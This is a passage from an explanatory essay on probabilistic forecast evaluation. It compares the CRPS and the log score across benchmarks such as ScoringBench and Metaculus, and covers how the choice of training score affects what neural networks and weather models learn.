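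But this finding doesn't directly apply to the ordinary CRPS. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that their transformed version isn't proper. An expert gets the best score when every true value falls at their median, and can approach this by giving distributions that are far too wide. The ordinary CRPS penalizes both excessive width and bias. If a Gaussian forecast has the right width but a mean one standard deviation too low, its expected score rises from 0.564σ to 0.835σ.

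The ordinary CRPS shares one limitation with their test. Under both the CRPS and the NLPD, a Gaussian forecast gets the same score whether it is 1 °C too low or 1 °C too high, so an average score can't distinguish a forecaster who is always 1 °C too low from one who alternates daily between the two errors. Nane and Cooke make a similar point with a forecaster who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads and gets the same total score for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails. To detect a consistent bias, the evaluator has to check the direction of the misses separately, for example by counting how often the outcome exceeds the forecast's median.

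## Do the two scores pick different winners in practice?

The most recent broad comparison comes from Landsgesell and colleagues, whose ScoringBench results of 8 September 2026 cover 51 models and 101 regression data sets. Many of the models are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. Such a network takes a new table's training rows as input and makes predictions without changing its weights. The other models include gradient-boosted trees and conventional neural networks. Each model had at most 2,400 training cases and 600 test cases per data set in each of five rounds.

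The benchmark ranks the models from 1 to 51 on every data set and averages the ranks. The published tables do this for the CRPS, the RMSE and the 90% interval score, which is the width of the forecast's central 90% interval plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Here are some of the positions, with the average rank in brackets:

| Model | CRPS | 90% interval score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
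| ExaOneTabular | 1 (8.7) | 1 (8.6) | 1 (8.6) |
| TabPFN v3 | 2 (8.7) | 2 (10.3) | 2 (9.9) |
| TabICLv2 | 12 (14.1) | 5 (12.6) | 13 (15.9) |
| TabPFN v2.6 | 28 (22.9) | 28 (22.8) | 22 (18.1) |
| Forest diffusion | 41 (41.4) | 50 (45.8) | 34 (35.5) |

The ranking depends on the score, as Landsgesell and colleagues emphasise, but mostly below the top, since the same three models lead all three tables. Many of the shifts are also small. Under the significance test they use, two models must differ by about 8 in average rank before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and dozens of pairs in the upper half of the table differ by less.

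Some differences are large under every score. Wrapping TabICLv2 in a conformal method, which rebuilds the forecast distribution from past errors, worsened its average rank from 14.1 to 32.0 on the CRPS, from 12.6 to 33.7 on the interval score and from 15.9 to 23.2 on the RMSE.

The tables also label each model's distance from the leader, and for most models the label is "negligible". The label is not very informative because the software calculates it from raw scores pooled across data sets with different units. The variation between data sets is therefore much larger than the variation between models, and even a model in 46th place on the CRPS is labelled negligibly different from the winner.

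### What ScoringBench does with the log score

The models output forecasts as histograms, quantiles, samples or densities. ScoringBench converts them all to a list of bins with a probability for each, and treats the density as flat within a bin so that the scores have exact formulas. For scores that need a density, it draws a smooth rising curve through the forecast's CDF, cuts the range into bins of equal width, and uses the curve's rise across each bin as that bin's probability. It computes the CRPS from the original forecast, without this smoothing.

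None of the published tables ranks the models by the plain log score. The appendix discusses it as an example of a score that requires a density, and warns that a score that doesn't suit a model's output, or is numerically unstable, can favour or penalize the model inappropriately. The closest substitute among the benchmark's scores is a density power divergence score,

$$\int f(x)^{1+\beta}\,dx - \left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right) f(y)^{\beta},$$

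with $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 1$ this is the quadratic score, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 it approaches the log score apart from a constant.

The substitute stays close to the log score for ordinary outcomes. Lowering the density at the outcome from 1 to 0.001 adds 6.7 points to the penalty, against 6.9 under the log score. But a density of zero adds only 101 points, where the log score would be infinite. The finite penalty is convenient for histograms, because an outcome can land in an empty bin, but it removes the NLPD's unbounded penalty, which is what most often reverses a ranking.

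So ScoringBench gives only indirect evidence about the NLPD and the CRPS. A companion paper, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), reports how strongly the models' results correlate across scores. Results under density-based scores correlated more strongly with each other than with results under the family of scores that contains the CRPS.

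Two proper scores can produce very different rankings when the outcomes are categories. Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers found in 2013 that rankings by the Brier score and by the log score had a correlation of only 0.15, according to Landsgesell and colleagues.

### The Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has published scores for two ways of combining its users' forecasts. The Community Prediction aggregates what users submit, while the Metaculus Prediction also adjusts the result, partly by extremising it, which makes it more confident. For continuous questions, the figures were:

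| | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.103 |
| Log score (higher is better) | 0.969 | 0.842 |

The Community Prediction won on both scores. It did 7% better on the CRPS, and the 13% difference on the log score is also in its favor, though it can look like a loss because Metaculus reports that score with the sign flipped. The 13% is meaningless as a percentage, since the log score's zero point is arbitrary.

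The two scores do give different margins. The two forecasts are roughly level on the CRPS, but the community has a clearer lead on the log score. The Community Prediction was overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, and extremising made it more so. Narrowing a forecast that has already missed badly hardly changes its CRPS but can greatly increase its log penalty.

### Which wrong forecasts each score prefers

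Machete offers a partial explanation for such differences. The earlier rain example can be adapted to a continuous quantity with the same percentages. Suppose a delivery has a 70% chance of arriving in the first hour and a 30% chance of arriving in the second, and is equally likely to arrive at any moment within each hour. One forecaster gives the first hour 90% and another gives it 50%. Their densities are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions.

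The CRPS gives both forecasters the same penalty, 0.027 hours, because the penalty is the integral of the squared error in the CDF and squaring removes the sign. Machete proves that this tie occurs whenever the errors are exact opposites. The log score ranks the less certain forecaster higher, as it did with the rain.

Real forecasters' errors are rarely exact opposites like these. A standard deviation that is double the correct value isn't the exact opposite of one that is half of it, and the CRPS does rank one above the other. In the earlier Gaussian example, it ranked the narrow forecast higher, while the log score ranked the wide one higher. The log score doesn't always favour the more uncertain forecast, though. Machete notes that when both forecasts are more uncertain than they should be, the log score tends to favour the less uncertain one.

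Machete would choose between scores according to which error does more harm. Underestimating the chance of a drought could leave a water company short of water, so Machete recommends the log score for seasonal drought forecasts. For inflation, Machete worries that exaggerating the chance of extreme price rises could cause panic buying, and recommends the spherical score, which favours forecasts that err towards certainty. I doubt the second recommendation is a good rule for evaluation, because a central bank also needs to know when its forecasters underestimate the chance of extreme inflation.

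The choice of score sometimes makes little difference. Machete describes a 2011 study by Gianna Boero, Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, who scored inflation forecasts from the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee and from a survey of outside forecasters. The quadratic, log and ranked probability scores ranked the two sets similarly. Among the individual outside forecasters, the ranked probability score distinguished good from bad more clearly than the quadratic score, which Boero, Smith and Wallis attributed to the ranked probability score's sensitivity to distance.

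### Training on one score and judging by the other

A score can also determine what a model learns, because researchers usually fit a forecasting model by choosing the parameters that give the best average score on past data. If the model can represent the true distribution and there is enough data, every strictly proper score leads to the same parameters. Otherwise, different scores can lead to different parameters.

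The warm mountain wind from the previous section, which adds 10 °C on 1% of days to a temperature that otherwise has a standard deviation of 1 °C, illustrates this. Suppose a model of the temperature's departure from its average can issue only one Gaussian, the same every day. With unlimited data, the two scores would fit it as follows:

| Score used for fitting | Fitted mean | Fitted standard deviation | Expected NLPD (nats) | Expected CRPS |
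|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.10 °C | 1.41 °C | 1.76 | 0.671 °C |
| CRPS | 0.02 °C | 1.02 °C | 1.90 | 0.653 °C |

Each fit does better on the score it was trained with. Training with the NLPD widens the Gaussian by 41%, which reduces the penalty on the rare windy days. Those days have almost no effect on the CRPS fit, which describes the other 99% well. A researcher who compared the two fits using only one of the scores could easily conclude that the other score is a poor way to train a model.

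Meteorologists have seen the same pattern. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) call it well known that fitting by CRPS tends to give narrower forecasts than maximum likelihood, which is fitting by the log score.

They studied what this means for extreme wind speeds in the UK, using three kinds of model: simple parametric distributions, neural networks that output a distribution's parameters, and generative networks that produce simulated values. The forecasts had to give the right overall probability of exceeding a high threshold, and the right distribution of wind speeds above it. None of the three kinds of model met this standard, so greater flexibility didn't solve the problem.

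Wessel and colleagues then changed the training objective, either by weighting extreme outcomes more heavily in the score or by adding a penalty for miscalibration in the tail. These changes can make forecasts of extreme winds more reliable, but they worsen forecasts of ordinary winds. The table above shows a similar trade-off, where the wider Gaussian makes fewer gross errors on windy days but is too wide on other days.

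### The winning score need not be the training score

In the wind example, a model trained on a score wins under that score. Real training is less tidy. Landsgesell and colleagues took one pretrained model, RealTabPFN v2.5, and continued training it with many different scores. In the September 2026 results, the average ranks of some of these versions were:

| Further training on | CRPS | 90% interval score | RMSE |
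|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous ranked log score | 11.1 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| Energy score with β = 0.5 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 14.3 |
| CRPS | 12.7 | 13.7 | 15.8 |
| Squared error | 14.8 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| 90% interval score | 19.7 | 15.5 | 20.2 |
| Cross-entropy (log score on bins) | 18.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Nothing further | 18.2 | 17.8 | 19.3 |

The best version in every column used the continuous ranked log score. Like the CRPS, this score evaluates a yes-or-no prediction at every threshold, but it uses the log score for each one instead of the Brier score. The version trained on the interval score did worse than most of the others on that same score. Further training on the log score of the bins barely improved the model, perhaps because its original training already used that kind of loss.

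The energy score in the second row generalises the CRPS by raising every distance to a power β:

$$\mathbb{E}|X-y|^{\beta} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|^{\beta}.$$

The energy score has an adjustable power, β, and larger values make big misses count for more. At β = 1 it is the CRPS, and at β = 2 it is the squared error of the mean. Landsgesell and colleagues illustrate the effect of β with single-number forecasts for points on a curve. One forecaster is always off by 0.1, and another is exactly right except in a fifteenth of the range, where it is off by 2. The second forecaster scores better at β = 0.2, but the first scores better at β = 1, with an average of 0.100 against 0.133 (lower is better).

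The version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every β tested, although one would expect the best results at each β to come from training with that β. The paper suggests that the score interacts with the length of training, the model's capacity and its other settings, but its experiments don't separate these causes. It therefore treats the training score as a setting to tune, separate from the score used for evaluation.

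These effects are modest. Training on squared error reduced the RMSE by about 1% on average, and most gaps between versions in the table are below the significance threshold of about 8. The reversals are consistent enough to show that matching the two scores doesn't guarantee better results, but they don't show that the continuous ranked log score is the best training objective in general.

### How log-score training can get stuck

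A more serious problem arises when a neural network learns a Gaussian's mean and variance together. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on an easy curve, $y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The network learned the curve in about 100,000 updates when trained on squared error, but when trained on the log score it still missed much of the curve after 10 million updates and predicted a wide band there instead.

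The true curve would have had the best log score, so the fault lies in how training gets there. A network learns by small steps that reduce its loss, and the size of each step depends on the slope of the loss. For the log score of a Gaussian, the slope with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}.$$

Early in training, the network fits some parts of the curve well and others badly. It learns a small $\sigma$ for the first and a large $\sigma$ for the second. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ then gives the well-fitted points far more influence on the next step, so the network improves them further and neglects the rest. Suppose one point has an error of 0.01 and another has an error of 0.3, and the network has matched $\sigma$ to the error in both cases. Their pulls on the mean are:

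| Training loss | Point with error 0.01 | Point with error 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (halved) | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Log score | 100 | 3.3 |
| Log score weighted by $\sigma$ | 1 | 1 |
| CRPS | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Under the log score, the second point, which is predicted worse, has a thirtieth of the first point's influence. This is useful if the second point is noisy and nobody could predict it better, but harmful if the network hasn't learned that region yet. The loss doesn't distinguish between these cases.

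The third row shows the remedy that Seitzer and colleagues recommend as a starting point. They multiply each case's log score by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treat that factor as a fixed weight when calculating the slope. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary log-score training, and β = 1 trains the mean as squared error would. They found that β = 0.5, which multiplies by $\sigma$, was generally the best compromise. (This β is unrelated to the one in the energy score.) They use the weighted loss only for training and still evaluate the results by the ordinary log score and the RMSE.

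The last row follows from the Gaussian formula for the CRPS, whose slope with respect to the mean always lies between −1 and 1. The CRPS therefore avoids this problem without any weighting.

The remedy improved the RMSE in all five of the following tasks, but improved the NLPD in only three:

| Task | RMSE, log score | RMSE, weighted | NLPD, log score | NLPD, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | −7.97 | −9.28 |
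| Robot arm moving an object | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | −18.7 | −24.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.237 | 0.151 | −2,116 | −2,220 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.170 | 0.125 | −1,940 | −1,639 |
| Depth in photographs | 0.385 | 0.379 | 4.52 | 7.50 |

For the sliding object, the RMSE fell by two-thirds, but the gain in NLPD is less certain because repeated runs of the ordinary training differed by several nats. In the last two rows, ordinary log-score training has a better NLPD but a worse RMSE, so the choice of method depends on which score the reader uses.

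Networks that predicted a Student t-distribution instead of a Gaussian did even better on the NLPD in most of these comparisons. On the robot-arm task, one reached an NLPD of −30.4, but its RMSE of 0.00117 was worse than the weighted Gaussian's. Seitzer and colleagues suspect that the t-distribution helps because it allows for mistakes in the predicted variance. Fat tails protected forecasters against a bad record in the same way.

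### Networks and weather models trained on the CRPS

Other researchers have dropped the Gaussian altogether. *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression* (Kelen, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an expected rainfall of 10 mm, which could mean a fairly certain 10 mm or a 10% chance of a 100 mm storm. A single Gaussian can't represent the second case.

Kelen and colleagues' network first processes the input, then adds random numbers to an inner layer and runs the remaining layers many times, producing one simulated value each time. The network doesn't supply a density, so it can't be trained with the log score, but the CRPS needs only the simulated values. The first term of the CRPS pulls these values towards the observed outcome, and the second pushes them apart. They also found a faster way to calculate the version of the score that is fair to random samples,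 with computation that grows only slightly faster than the number of samples.

They say that the uncorrected version would make a network underconfident, but Ferro's calculations for ensembles showed the opposite effect.

The main competitor to this approach is the mixture density network, which outputs a weighted sum of several Gaussians and is trained with the log score. Kelen and colleagues wrote their own version and obtained much better scores than earlier papers had reported for it. Part of the difference between published methods may therefore come from how carefully they were implemented, and choosing a different score can't correct for that.

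In weather forecasting, training on the CRPS goes back at least to 2005, when Gneiting and colleagues used it to fit Gaussian forecasts to the output of weather models. Stephan Rasp and Sebastian Lerch did the same with neural networks in 2018. ECMWF has since used the CRPS to train a global machine-learning model, AIFS-CRPS.

### Who uses which score

Machine-learning papers on neural networks and Gaussian processes mostly report the NLPD, usually next to the RMSE, largely out of habit. In 2015, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams assembled a set of regression tasks from the UCI repository. Kelen and colleagues observe that this set became the standard test of uncertainty, and that many papers report both the NLPD and the RMSE on it. The NLPD also takes no extra work to report, since maximum likelihood already minimizes it during training.

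Benchmarks for tabular models have used an even narrower range of measures. Landsgesell and colleagues criticise two leading ones, TabArena and TALENT, for scoring only point predictions, using metrics such as the RMSE, even though several of the models they test produce full distributions.

Meteorologists prefer the CRPS partly because their forecasts are usually ensembles and their outcomes include many days with exactly zero rain. Epidemiologists who share forecasts as a few quantiles, as the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub did, also have no density to score, so they use the weighted interval score.

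Economists use both scores, since their models often produce a density. Gustafsson and Villani kept the log score and worked on computing it more reliably. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* reports both the log score and the CRPS.
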